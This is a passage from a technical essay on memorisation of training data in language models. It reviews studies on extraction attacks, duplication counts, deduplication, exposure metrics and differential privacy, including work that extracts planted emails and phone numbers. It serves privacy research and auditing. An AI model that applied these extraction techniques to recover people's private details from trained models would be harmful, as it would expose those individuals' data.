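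A distance threshold can also miss a likeness that any viewer would notice. Given the prompt "A Photograph of Barack Obama", Stable Diffusion produced an obvious picture of him, but its distance from every training image was above 0.3. The picture doesn't count as memorised, because the model had learned his face from many different photographs. Similarly, a language model can learn a fact from many documents that express it in different words.

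### Claims of memorisation after one exposure

A model may be trained on a passage more than once even if the passage appears in only one document, but some researchers claim that a model can memorise a passage after a single exposure.

Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab are sceptical. They describe the liver enzyme passage, which Pythia completed before its training had reached it, as an illusion of single-exposure memorisation. In a controlled experiment, they continued training two copies of a partly trained Pythia model, one on the ordinary data and the other on the same data with a chosen sequence inserted at a fixed frequency. Any difference between the copies must then come from the inserted sequence. They found that a model needed many repetitions before it reproduced a sequence word for word, and that well-trained models had more difficulty memorising sequences with shuffled tokens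 than ordinary text. The second finding suggests that a model uses its general knowledge of language to fill in parts of a memorised passage.

Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, reach the opposite conclusion. They studied Pythia-1B and Amber-7B, and selected passages that occurred once, early in training. To exclude simple patterns, they kept only passages that a compression program could shorten by no more than about a fifth. At several later stages of training, they gave the model 32 tokens of each passage and counted the edits needed to turn its output into the next 64 tokens of the passage.

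The models failed to reproduce most of the passages. But for some, the output was far from the original at one stage of training and close to it at a later one, with no further exposure that the researchers could detect. They call these latent memories. They could often bring one out early by adding a small amount of random noise to the model's parameters and keeping the best of 200 attempts. Sampling 200 outputs from the unaltered model did not bring them out. Adding noise also failed on passages the model had not memorised or had not yet encountered.

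Duan and colleagues' definition of a repeat is the weak point. They excluded a passage if another training example shared a run of at least 30 tokens with it. A near-copy with one word changed in every 25 would escape this check but, according to measurements by Shilov and colleagues, would still contribute a lot to memorisation. The two passages that Duan and colleagues print look like text that would have such near-copies. One is an automated reply that directs users of a technical help channel to its Spanish-language version, and the other is a website disclaimer about checking product claims with the manufacturer. Later in training, the model reproduced the meaning of the automated reply fluently but in different wording, which it may well have learned from other versions of the reply.

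The noise experiment doesn't rule this out. Duan and colleagues chose the latent group because the model came close to reproducing those passages later in training, which favours text with near-copies in the later data. They did not choose the unseen passages this way. A fairer comparison would use unseen passages that the model later completed. Planting random strings once each would be better still, since a random string has no near-copies. The evidence for word-for-word memorisation after a single exposure is therefore thin. The GPT-2 findings don't depend on that evidence, since they concern document counts.

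### Strings with no exact copy

The condition "at most k" has no lower limit, so it allows a count of zero. An original sentence that a model produces as its most likely output therefore satisfies the formula for 1-eidetic memorisation, although no training example contains it. Carlini and colleagues' treatment of the GPT-2 sample about the murder shows that they did not intend this. Requiring a count of at least 1 would fix the problem, but it would also exclude some strings that models do seem to have memorised.

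In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. A model with 1.6 billion parameters, the size of the largest GPT-2, did so for about 152,000 documents. The researchers then deleted every exact copy of those 50-token passages and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40 per cent of them.

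Liu and colleagues searched the data for text similar to a random selection of these surviving passages and found near-copies every time. They then used a much stricter filter, which deleted any 50-token stretch that shared five consecutive tokens with one of the passages. The share that the retrained model completed fell to about 1 per cent, and those it still completed were mostly predictable sequences, such as counting in Roman numerals. They conclude that exact overlap is a poor test of whether a text was in the training data.

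Cooper and colleagues object to using such results as evidence that extraction is unreliable. They argue that a model trained on a near-copy of a text has effectively been trained on the text itself. They count a string as training data if any training passage lies within a chosen distance of it. Most of the surviving passages would then be training data, and completing them would count as memorisation.

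The two groups disagree less than this suggests, since Liu and colleagues describe many of the passages as de facto members of the training set. Both accounts imply that a model can memorise a text whose exact count is zero, and that a successful completion can show that the model was trained on a close variant instead of the text itself. The natural remedy is to define k as the image definition does, by stating a distance and counting everything within it.

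A second experiment by Liu and colleagues shows the limits of that remedy. They took recent texts of about 1,000 characters, including part of a news article and a post about a quantum computing chip, and made up to 2,000 corrupted versions of each. In one method, they replaced about half the tokens, at random positions that changed each time. After brief further training on these versions, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters reproduced the original exactly. In another method, they randomly switched letters between capitals and lower case. A person can still read the result, but it breaks into almost entirely different tokens, so it would count as unrelated text if distance were measured in tokens. Larger models often recovered the original from these versions too.

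Liu and colleagues argue that a definition based only on overlap ignores the fact that nobody could make 2,000 corrupted versions of a text without having the text. Ordinary web data is unlikely to contain such an elaborate set of versions, though they note that it does contain excerpts, as well as transcripts with misspellings and missing capitals. A developer who wanted to hide the use of a particular document could prepare corrupted versions like these, and every count based on matching tokens would be zero.

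## How the number of copies changes what can be extracted

A string with more copies in the training data is usually easier to extract, however the copies are counted. The relation is steep, but it varies with the model, the prompt and the size of the training data, so no fixed number of copies separates the strings a model will reproduce from those it won't.

### Reddit links in a single document

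The GPT-2 researchers found a natural test in one document from Pastebin, a site where people post plain text. It listed links to discussions on a Reddit forum, some of which occurred hundreds of times. Each link contained a random six-character code, which a model could hardly guess. The researchers gave three sizes of GPT-2 the part that all the links shared, sampled 10,000 random continuations from each model, and checked which links the models produced.

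The largest model produced every link that occurred 33 times or more. A model with 345 million parameters produced about half of the links, and one with 117 million produced none. When the researchers supplied the six-character code and used beam search, the middle model produced four more links, and the smallest produced one, which occurred 359 times.

The largest model failed to reproduce the links that occurred 17 times or fewer. However, 33 occurrences is not the minimum for extraction, since one of the random strings described earlier was extracted despite occurring only ten times in its document. All the links have a document count of 1, so of the two counts, only the occurrence count helps predict which links can be extracted.

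### Ten copies, a thousand times the output

A handful of links from one page may not be representative. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (*Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, 2022) measured how the number of copies of a text affects how often a model generates it, across whole datasets of web text and using models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They counted how often each run of 100 characters occurs in the training data, generated text without a prompt, and scaled the results as if the models had generated as much text as the training data contains.

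On average, the models generated passages with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as passages with one copy, which they almost never generated. If they had generated passages in proportion to the number of copies, the ratio would have been ten. If the observed pattern held at every number of copies, the rate would rise with the cube of that number, so doubling the copies would multiply the rate by eight.

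Part of the reason may be that small gains in probability compound over a passage. A model that gives each of 25 tokens a probability of 0.7 produces all of them about once in 7,500 attempts. At 0.92 per token, it succeeds about once in eight attempts. But compounding would make the curve steeper for longer passages, and Kandpal and colleagues found nearly the same curve at every length they tried and did not settle on a cause.

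The pattern also held when the model or the sampling method changed. At every level of repetition, the larger of two otherwise similar models copied more, and sampling methods that favour likely tokens led to more copying. Doubling the number of passes over the training data roughly tripled the rate of copying, whether a passage had few copies or many.

An attacker who generates text without a prompt must also recognise which outputs are copies. Kandpal and colleagues tested three of the scores from the GPT-2 study, and the best was the comparison with a smaller model. When set to wrongly flag only one new passage in 1,000, it caught 60 per cent of copied passages with many duplicates in the training data, but 10 per cent of those with a single copy. Rare text is therefore harder to extract because the model seldom produces it and an attacker often overlooks it when it does appear.

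### Copies, model size and prompt length

Discoverable extraction tests what a model can repeat, not just what it tends to repeat unprompted, by giving it the start of a training passage and checking whether it produces the rest. In their 2022 follow-up, Carlini and colleagues ran this test on GPT-Neo, a family of models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. They grouped passages by how many copies appeared in the training data, from 2 to about 900, and picked 1,000 from each group. They then had the models generate the next 50 tokens using greedy decoding.

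The share of passages that the models completed rose log-linearly with the number of copies, so each doubling added roughly the same number of percentage points. The share also rose log-linearly with model size and prompt length, and a tenfold increase in parameters added 19 percentage points.

Better general prediction does not explain these results. GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters completed 40 per cent of the passages, while a GPT-2 model of similar size, trained on different data, completed about 6 per cent. The passages GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences, common phrases and repetitions of a few tokens.

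A log-linear rise is much gentler than the thousandfold difference that Kandpal and colleagues found, but the two measurements are compatible. Kandpal and colleagues counted how often a model produced a passage without being asked for it, while Carlini and colleagues counted how many passages a model could complete when given a strong hint. A hint can make a model produce a passage that it would almost never start on its own.

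The relation was less consistent in other models. A T5 model with 3 billion parameters, trained to fill in gaps in a text, restored only 3.5 per cent of passages that had 100 copies, while a GPT-Neo model of about the same size completed 53.6 per cent of such passages from 150-token prompts. T5 models also restored passages with 138 to 158 copies more often than passages with 159 to 196. The researchers found that the less repeated passages consisted mainly of blank space, which is easy to predict. A text's predictability can therefore outweigh a modest difference in the number of copies.

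### Outputs traced to complete training data

*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* compares what recent models repeat with and without a hint. The researchers tested three openly released models: Comma, with 7 billion parameters; DFM Decoder, a version of Comma trained further on mostly Danish text; and OLMo 3, with 32 billion parameters. All the training data is public, so they could search the full dataset for every output.

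The researchers used five kinds of input: no prompt, a single common word, an everyday sentence, a sentence resembling the training data, and the first 50 tokens of a real training document. For each kind, they sampled 10,000 outputs of up to 256 tokens and looked for copied runs of at least 50 tokens.

Prompts made of everyday sentences led to such a run in fewer than 1 per cent of outputs, and prompts taken from the starts of training documents did so in 9 to 14 per cent. Unprompted outputs contained one more often, in 17.7 per cent of cases for Comma and 41.4 per cent for OLMo 3. For each output with a long run, the researchers then counted how often the first 50 tokens of its longest run occur in the training data. The table covers unprompted outputs and omits DFM Decoder's English data, because that model mostly wrote Danish without a prompt.

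| Model and training data | Outputs with a long copied run | 1 copy | 2 to 9 copies | 10 to 99 copies | 100 or more copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, Common Pile | 17.7% | 18% | 24% | 18% | 40% |
| DFM Decoder, Danish Dynaword | 11.0% | 20% | 51% | 23% | 6% |
| OLMo 3, Dolma 3 | 41.4% | under 1% | 39% | 30% | 31% |

Most of the copied text was of little interest. Of 94 long unprompted matches from Comma, 50 contained a licence or copyright notice, 47 looked like code, some were both, and 30 were neither. For OLMo 3, 72 of 100 matches were code, much of it from coding exercises. DFM Decoder reproduced formulaic notices of sales, rentals and auctions from old Danish newspapers. The researchers chose the longest matches for this check, so the proportions may differ for shorter ones.

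Comma also reproduced rare text. When the researchers counted only runs with a single copy in the training data, 6.6 per cent of Comma's unprompted outputs contained one, compared with 5.1 per cent when they supplied the start of a training document. As with GPT-2, the model may have been trained on that single copy several times, because Comma's training went over its data more than four times on average. Some of these runs may also have near-copies in the data.

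The effect of repetition is clearest in tests for one particular passage. The researchers prompted Comma with the starts of 1,000 random training documents and checked whether it produced the true next 50 tokens. Comma did so in 0.9 per cent of attempts for passages with one copy, 1.1 per cent for those with two to nine, and 48.5 per cent for those with ten or more. Only 26 of the 1,000 passages had ten or more copies, but they account for about 59 per cent of the successful extractions. The 938 passages with a single copy account for most of the rest, because there are so many of them.

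### Planted emails and phone numbers

Natural data makes it hard to isolate the effect of repetition, because frequently copied text tends to differ from other text. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) controlled the number of copies directly. They studied fine-tuning, in which a developer further trains an existing model on a smaller dataset, such as a company's own records.

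The researchers added 800 email addresses and phone numbers to a fine-tuning dataset of 75,000 examples. Each appeared 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times, along with the text that preceded it. They trained four models, each with 1 to 2 billion parameters, for three passes over the data. Then they prompted the models with the text preceding each address or number and checked whether greedy decoding produced it. The table gives the share they extracted, averaged over three training runs.

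| Model | 1 copy | 2 copies | 5 copies | 10 copies | 20 copies | 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 0.2% | 16.4% | 64.4% | 94.7% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.8% | 9.1% | 46.9% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 7.7% | 61.7% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.3% | 45.8% |

With ten copies of each secret, nearly nine in ten secrets were extracted from Gemma 2 and none from VaultGemma. VaultGemma's developers had originally trained it with differential privacy, a method that limits the influence of each training record. That protection does not extend to records added later, and with 50 copies of each secret, almost half were extracted from VaultGemma.

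Each column uses different secrets, so some groups might have been easier to memorise than others. To check this, Noor and colleagues trained Gemma 2 on the same 50 secrets at five levels of repetition. Extraction rose from zero with one copy to 36 per cent with five, 90 per cent with ten and 98 per cent with fifty. This is strong evidence that repetition caused the increase.

The differences between models are less certain, because they depend on how the researchers trained them. In separate runs, Noor and colleagues chose the settings that gave each model the best results on ordinary tasks. Gemma 3 then reproduced 94 per cent of the secrets with ten copies, up from 1 per cent. It also reproduced about 30 per cent of those with one copy, though this figure varied widely between runs. A developer who fine-tunes a model on private records therefore can't assume that records that appear only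 once are safe.

Noor and colleagues also repeated the main experiment with differentially private training, which limits, or clips, the effect of each example on each training step and then adds random noise. Clipping alone cut the extraction rate for Llama from 64 to 2 per cent with ten copies, but raised it for Gemma 3 from 62 to 83 per cent with 50 copies. With both clipping and noise, the researchers extracted nothing in 9,600 attempts, even from the groups with 50 copies. They still extracted nothing when they drew ten random samples for each secret.

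The protection made the models less accurate. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Llama's accuracy fell from 79 to 47 per cent, and VaultGemma's fell to 32 per cent, about what guessing among three answers would give. A model that has learned so little would be unlikely to reveal secrets anyway. Gemma 2 is better evidence that the method works. In the runs with tuned settings, it revealed none of the secrets under differential privacy and still scored 79 per cent, compared with 87 per cent without differential privacy.

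The result at 50 copies is an observation about these attacks, and differential privacy does not guarantee it. The guarantee limits the effect of one training example, but 50 identical examples can have a much larger combined effect. Kandpal and colleagues therefore argue that developers should remove duplicates even when they train with differential privacy.

### A number of copies or a share of the data

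The effect of repeating a text ten times may depend on the size of the dataset. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, tested this by training models from scratch on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. They inserted the same book passages, invented biographies and test questions into both datasets, and randomly assigned each item to appear between 0 and 256 times.

For the same number of copies, the models trained on more text memorised less on nearly every test. Wei and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on how frequent a text is relative to the size of the dataset. A password that appears once is more exposed in a small dataset than in a large one. They suggest that developers can dilute sensitive text by training on more data.

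Two dataset sizes are enough to show that size matters, but not that memorisation depends only on the repeated text's share of the dataset. For example, 16 copies in 100 billion tokens make up the same share as 80 copies in 500 billion, but the experiment does not establish that a model would memorise both equally. A larger dataset also puts more unrelated text between the copies, which gives a model more opportunity to forget them.

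The timing experiments by Wei and colleagues suggest that forgetting matters a great deal. The finished model had not memorised the texts when they were inserted only during the first quarter of training. Inserting the same number of copies in the last quarter led to more memorisation than spreading copies over the whole run.

*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) ranked training sequences from most to least frequent and counted how many presentations a model needed to memorise each one. Rarer sequences needed fewer presentations. In 12-layer models, the number fell with roughly the 0.7th power of the rank, so a sequence ten times further down the ranking needed about a fifth as many. Rarer sequences tend to appear later in training, and the researchers infer that models memorise more efficiently as training goes on. A copy seen late in training can therefore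 contribute more to memorisation than an early one.

In the tracing study, Comma produced the true continuation of passages with ten or more copies in 48.5 per cent of attempts. OLMo 3 did so in only 2.8 per cent, although it is more than four times larger. Dilution may help explain the difference, because OLMo 3's dataset has about 6 trillion tokens, 13 times as many as Comma's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

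In eidetic memorisation, then, how easily a string with a given k can be extracted depends on the dataset. Adding a trillion tokens of unrelated text makes a phone number harder to extract, but its k stays the same and the phone number is just as private.

### What deduplication removes and leaves

Since repetition has such a large effect, removing copies before training is an obvious remedy. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* that simple cleaning can leave many copies behind. C4, a large collection of web pages, still contained one 61-word sentence about wedding designs more than 60,000 times, even though its developers had already removed repeated paragraphs.

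The first of Lee and colleagues' two methods finds exact repeats of at least 50 tokens. It joins all the documents into one long sequence and sorts every position alphabetically by the text that follows. This puts identical passages next to each other, so a single scan can find them. The method then deletes the repeated passage and leaves the rest of the document in place.

The second method finds whole documents that are nearly identical. It breaks each document into overlapping runs of five tokens and estimates how many runs two documents share. If the overlap is high, it counts the edits needed to turn one into the other, and treats the pair as duplicates if they are more than 80 per cent similar by that measure. This catches pages built from templates, such as flight advertisements that differ only in the cities and dates.

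The exact method marked 7 per cent of the tokens in C4 as part of a repeated passage, and 19 per cent in a collection of news articles. Models trained on the deduplicated data copied far less and predicted new text at least as well. Kandpal and colleagues later drew a million samples from two of the same models and counted distinct copied passages of 400 characters. The count fell from about 1.4 million with the original training data to 68,000 with the deduplicated data.

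Deduplication helped less when researchers supplied a hint. In their 2022 follow-up, Carlini and colleagues tested these models on passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original data. The model trained without exact repeats completed 1.2 per cent of them, and the model trained on the original data completed 3.6 per cent. Deduplication did not help for passages with more than about 100 original copies. The researchers suggest this is because no practical method catches every version of a heavily repeated text. Removing exact repeats would leave behind the near-copies described earlier.

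Deduplication can also miss short strings. A phone number takes up only a few tokens. If forty pages give the same number in forty different sentences, no run of 50 tokens repeats, so the exact method leaves all forty copies in place. The near-duplicate method leaves them too, unless the pages are alike as a whole. Lee and colleagues found that 90 per cent of the entries in a dataset of single sentences were shorter than 50 tokens, so the exact method could not match them. Lowering the 50-token minimum would catch more short strings, but it would also delete ordinary phrases that many people use independently.

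Deduplication also leaves one copy of everything, and some single copies remain extractable. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2025) tested Pythia models trained on deduplicated data and extracted less from them than from the ordinary versions. Combining prompts of several lengths with models of several sizes and from several stages of training still increased the yield considerably, because one combination often produced passages that another missed.

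Models also memorise some text in fine-tuning that is not duplicated. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) fine-tuned models on a million short sequences from each of six sources. One of the models, Pythia 1.4B, memorised 0.015 per cent of general web text but 4.6 per cent of a collection of company emails. The researchers attribute much of the memorisation of emails and chats to duplicated and templated text. They then excluded duplicates and found that they could usually predict which of the remaining sequences a model would memorise, using only measurements from before fine-tuning. The best signals included how well the model already predicted a sequence and how quickly it could learn it.

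Copied text can therefore fall twentyfold without harm falling as much. Much of the text that disappears is repeated notices and templates, and removing duplicates does not directly protect a private detail that only ever appeared on one page.

### Multiplying reproduction by harm

Models mostly repeat common text. Rare text is harder to extract but more often sensitive, so neither the amount of copying nor the rarity of the text measures harm on its own. A simple combined measure is how often the model outputs a string multiplied by the harm done each time.

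The figures below are invented for illustration, and the unit of harm is arbitrary. I assume that the model generates a string with ten copies 1,000 times as often as a string with one, in line with the average that Kandpal and colleagues measured.

| String | Pages that contain it | Reproductions per billion outputs | Harm per reproduction | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software licence | 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.0001 | 10 |
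| Private phone number on a copied customer list | 10 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Private phone number on one page | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The model outputs the licence most often, and the number on one page does the most harm each time it is output. But the number on ten pages does the most harm in total, because it has enough copies for the model to output it fairly often and is still private. If deduplication reduced the ten copies to one, that number's total harm would fall from 1,000 to 1.

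The result depends on how many strings of each kind the training data contains. If 20 phone numbers appear on ten pages each and 10,000 appear on one page each, the first group accounts for 20,000 units of harm and the second for 50,000, even though the model rarely outputs any given number in the second group.

Rarity protects people much better against accidental disclosure than against someone searching for a particular person. The table assumes unprompted output, where a number that is on only one page appears once in a billion attempts. An attacker who already has the text before the number might succeed once in a hundred attempts, or ten million times as often. That is close to the rate for single-copy passages in Comma.

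Multiplication also counts the thousandth reproduction as just as harmful as the first. For a phone number, most of the damage may come the first time a hostile person sees it. The probability that such a person ever sees the number is then the more useful figure, and an average rate of reproduction does not provide it.

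## Other definitions that separate rare from common memorisation

Counting the training documents that contain a string can distinguish a leaked phone number from a recited licence, but it requires access to the training data and a decision about what counts as a copy. Other definitions use the model's probabilities, or how a model behaves when trained without the text. These often give different results from k, and some do not separate rare from common text. In the examples below, Rosa Lind's phone number appears on one training page and a software licence on 10,000.

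### Exposure

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini and colleagues define the exposure of a planted secret s as

exposure(s) = log₂ |R| − log₂ rank(s)

R is the set of possible secrets, of size |R|, and the rank of s is its position when R is sorted from most to least probable under the model. There are a billion nine-digit numbers, so the number ranked first has an exposure of log₂ 10⁹, or about 30, and one ranked in the middle has an exposure of 1. Each extra point of exposure halves the number of guesses an attacker needs when trying candidates in this order.

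Ranking a billion candidates takes a long time, so the researchers can also estimate exposure from a random sample. If one candidate in 1,000 is at least as probable as the secret, the exposure is about 10. If the secret ranks near the top, the sample may contain no candidate that is at least as probable. The researchers then fit a curve to the sampled scores and extrapolate.

The exposure formula doesn't include the number of copies, but more copies usually mean higher exposure. In a translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs, inserting a social security number once made it about 1,000 times as likely as it would be by chance, and inserting it four times led to complete memorisation. In Smart Compose, which Google trained on over a billion sequences, a phrase inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10.

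A secret with a document count of 1 can therefore have almost any exposure, and one with 10,000 copies can have the maximum. Only the experiment's design accounts for rarity, because the researchers choose random secrets and decide how often to insert them. Exposure also doesn't require greedy decoding to produce the secret, as was the case with the planted number 281265017.

Exposure isn't defined for the licence, because its wording was not drawn at random from a set of equally plausible licences. The measure suits strings with a fixed format, such as phone numbers and passwords. Even for these, the maximum score depends on the format, and a four-digit PIN can't score above 13.3 however well the model has memorised it.

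### Counterfactual memorisation

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, wanted to filter out common text without choosing a cut-off. They drew on a distinction in psychology between semantic memory, which holds general knowledge, and episodic memory, which holds particular events. Their measure compares models trained with a document x to models trained without it:

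mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x ∈ S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x ∉ S]

S is a random subset of the training data, and A(S) is the model trained on S. M is the share of tokens in x that the model predicts correctly given the true text before each one. E is the average over many subsets and training runs.

Suppose 1,000 pages are copies of the same notice, and a model trained on all of them predicts 98 per cent of the notice's tokens correctly. If a developer deletes one page and trains again, the new model still learns from 999 copies and predicts about 98 per cent correctly. Each of the 1,000 pages therefore has a score of about zero, although the model can recite the notice. For Lind's page, the accuracy might be 90 per cent with the page in the training data and 30 per cent without it, which gives a score of 0.6.

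Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models on each of three datasets, using a random quarter of about two million documents for each model. Any given document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300, so the same 400 models provided scores for every document in a dataset. Training a separate pair of models for every document would have taken too much compute, and random variation between two runs would have hidden the effect of one document.

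With this design, a model trained without one copy of a text may still be trained on another. If the text has n copies, the chance that the model sees none of the others is 0.75^(n−1). The table assumes that one copy raises accuracy from 30 to 90 per cent and that additional copies have no effect.

| Copies of the text | Chance that a model without this copy has no other | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.60 |
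| 2 | 75% | 0.45 |
| 5 | 32% | 0.19 |
| 10 | 8% | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | almost 0% | 0.00 |

The score falls gradually as the number of copies grows. A text that models memorise only after training on several copies would instead score low with one copy and highest at some intermediate number, where one extra copy makes the most difference.

In a dataset of news articles, Zhang and colleagues found about 38,000 documents with at least one near-duplicate. Among these, documents with more near-duplicates tended to have lower scores, but the correlation was only moderate (−0.39).

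The measure can also give a low score to a text that occurs once. Two articles about new share options, identical except for details such as the company and the prices, each scored about 0.036, because the models could learn the wording from other articles in the series. An exact search for either article would probably give a document count of 1. An old press release in capital letters scored 0.65. Garbled text sometimes scored low because models predicted it badly even after training on it.

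A high score does not show that anyone can extract the text. A model that gets 90 per cent of tokens right, with the true text supplied at every step, may fail to produce a full sentence unaided. The score is also an average over many models, whereas k-eidetic memorisation concerns one particular model. The models in this study were small, with about 112 million parameters, and trained for 60 passes over their data, far more than is usual for large models.

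### Differential privacy

Differential privacy also compares training with and without a record, but it limits the difference in advance instead of measuring it afterwards. A training method A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set O of possible trained models,

Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ

The probabilities come from the randomness in training, including the noise that the method adds. O could be the set of models that give Lind's phone number in response to a certain prompt. The inequality limits how much more likely training is to produce such a model when the training data includes her page. A smaller ε means a stricter limit, and δ is a small extra allowance.

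The limit for several records follows by adding them one at a time. Let D₀ be a dataset without the phone number, and let D₁, D₂, …, D_k contain one, two and up to k records with it. Each dataset differs from the one before by a single record. If δ is zero, the definition applies at every step:

Pr[A(D_k) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D_{k−1}) ∈ O] ≤ e^(2ε) × Pr[A(D_{k−2}) ∈ O] ≤ … ≤ e^(kε) × Pr[A(D₀) ∈ O]

For ε = 2, the factor is e², or about 7.4, for one record and e²⁰, or about 485 million, for ten. Suppose a model trained without the number has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing it. One record can raise that chance to at most 7.4 in a billion, and ten can raise it to at most 49 per cent. For eleven, the formula gives a value above 1, so it no longer limits the probability. If δ is above zero, the limit increases by δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1).

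Protection weakens with repetition because the method hides the presence of each record separately. Hiding the only record that contains the number also hides the number, but if ten records contain it, the model may still learn it from the other nine. However, e^(kε) is an upper bound, and a model may memorise far less than it allows. In the planted-email experiment, Noor and colleagues extracted nothing from models trained this way, even with 50 copies.

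Of the alternatives, differential privacy is the closest to k in how it counts repetition, since a record that repeats a link 300 times is still one record. The licence appears on 10,000 pages, so the limit on how much those pages can together affect the model is too loose to matter, and the model can learn the text. Unlike k, the guarantee has no cut-off and doesn't depend on what anyone later extracts.

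It does depend on what the developer treats as a record. In *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) object that private information in text often has no clear borders. In their example, Alice texts her friends about her divorce, and one of them texts another about it. Protecting each message, or even all of Alice's messages, does not protect the information, because her friends' messages contain it too.

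### What VaultGemma's guarantee covers

Google released VaultGemma, one of the models in the planted-email experiment, in September 2025. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) gives the model's privacy guarantee as ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. With that δ, the extra allowance for ten records is still below one percentage point.

The developers split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together, so a sequence is not always one document. They also sampled some documents repeatedly, up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources. Each repeat counts as a separate record. A phone number that appears in only one document could therefore be in seven records, which raises the ceiling from a factor of 7.4 to a factor of about 1.2 million (e¹⁴).

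Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain the guarantee in *VaultGemma*, a blog post announcing the model. If a fact occurs in a single sequence, VaultGemma "essentially does not know that fact", but if many sequences contain it, the model will generally be able to provide it. They add that protecting each user's data as a whole would be better where developers can tell which data belong to which user.

VaultGemma's developers tested it by giving it the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages. It never produced the next 50 tokens, even when they allowed 10 per cent of the text to differ. Every earlier Gemma model they compared had some detectable memorisation.

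Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, tested repeated text and got a different result. They used 14,460 passages that, by their account, each occur at least five times in the Pile. VaultGemma completed 7.6 per cent of them exactly, compared with 10.9 per cent for Gemma 2 2B, a larger model trained on similar data without differential privacy.

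Neither test contradicts the guarantee, which is weak for repeated text. The 7.6 per cent is hard to interpret because some completions may have been predictable, and Diwan and colleagues did not test comparable passages from outside the training data. In one of their examples, though, the model was given the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a 40-digit code that looks random, and produced the second half. There are about 10²⁴ possible second halves, so the model could not have predicted the right one from general knowledge.

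The protection also reduces what the model knows. On a trivia test, VaultGemma scored 11 per cent, while Gemma 3, with the same number of parameters, scored 40 per cent. Part of the gap may come from harmless facts that appear in only a few sequences, because the method treats them the same as private ones.

### Extraction in one attempt or many

Discoverable extraction ignores rarity altogether. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, write the usual test as follows. A training passage z consists of a opening tokens and m further tokens, and it is extractable if

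G(z₁, …, z_a) = (z_{a+1}, …, z_{a+m})

G stands for running the model on the opening tokens with a chosen decoding method, usually greedy decoding. The result is yes or no, so the test misses strings that greedy decoding narrowly fails to produce. In one example with Pythia 12B, greedy decoding failed only because the model ranked the correct token second at position 37 of the 50-token ending. Random sampling from the top 40 tokens had a 16.2 per cent chance of reproducing the whole ending.

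Hayes and colleagues therefore allow several attempts. If q is the probability of producing the ending in one attempt, a passage is (n, p)-discoverably extractable when

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≥ p

The left side is the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds. For q = 0.162, that probability is more than 50 per cent after four attempts and at least 95 per cent after 17. An attacker who can check the result, for instance by dialling a phone number, may not mind 16 failures. The test also takes little compute, because researchers can calculate q by running the true passage through the model once.

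Neither formula uses the number of copies. The model may output the licence on the first attempt and the phone number only after 300, but both then count as extractable. Hayes and colleagues leave it to developers to tolerate less extraction of personal information than of generic phrases. In effect, someone has to judge how sensitive a string is, regardless of its count.

### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

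Researchers can also run an extraction test first and sort the results afterwards. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, did this for Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted a sequence as memorised if the model, given 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. With c as the number of copies, their categories are:

| Category | Rule |
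|---|---|
| Recitation | c ≥ 6 |
| Reconstruction | the sequence repeats a short pattern or counts upwards |
| Recollection | c ≤ 5, and the sequence does neither |

They chose the cut-off by comparing the perplexity of memorised and unmemorised sequences at each number of copies. Perplexity differed most between the two groups at six copies. It was almost the same for heavily repeated text, so it no longer helped predict memorisation. The cut-off therefore marks a change in how well memorisation can be predicted and does not measure harm.

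These rules classify the licence as recitation and the phone number as recollection. Recitation made up most of the memorised text in every model, but recollection's share grew from 4.5 per cent in the smallest model to 11.3 per cent in the largest. Much of the recollected prose was legal or religious text, and Prashanth and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised small differences between versions. Recollected text is therefore often a rare variant of a common text.

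The sorting gives a different result from k when a string is repeated within a document. The nine random strings that GPT-2 memorised from single documents are 1-eidetic, but each occurs at least ten times in its document, so all nine would count as recitation. The sorting also has a sharp cutoff between five copies and six, whereas Carlini and colleagues' definition leaves a continuous spectrum.

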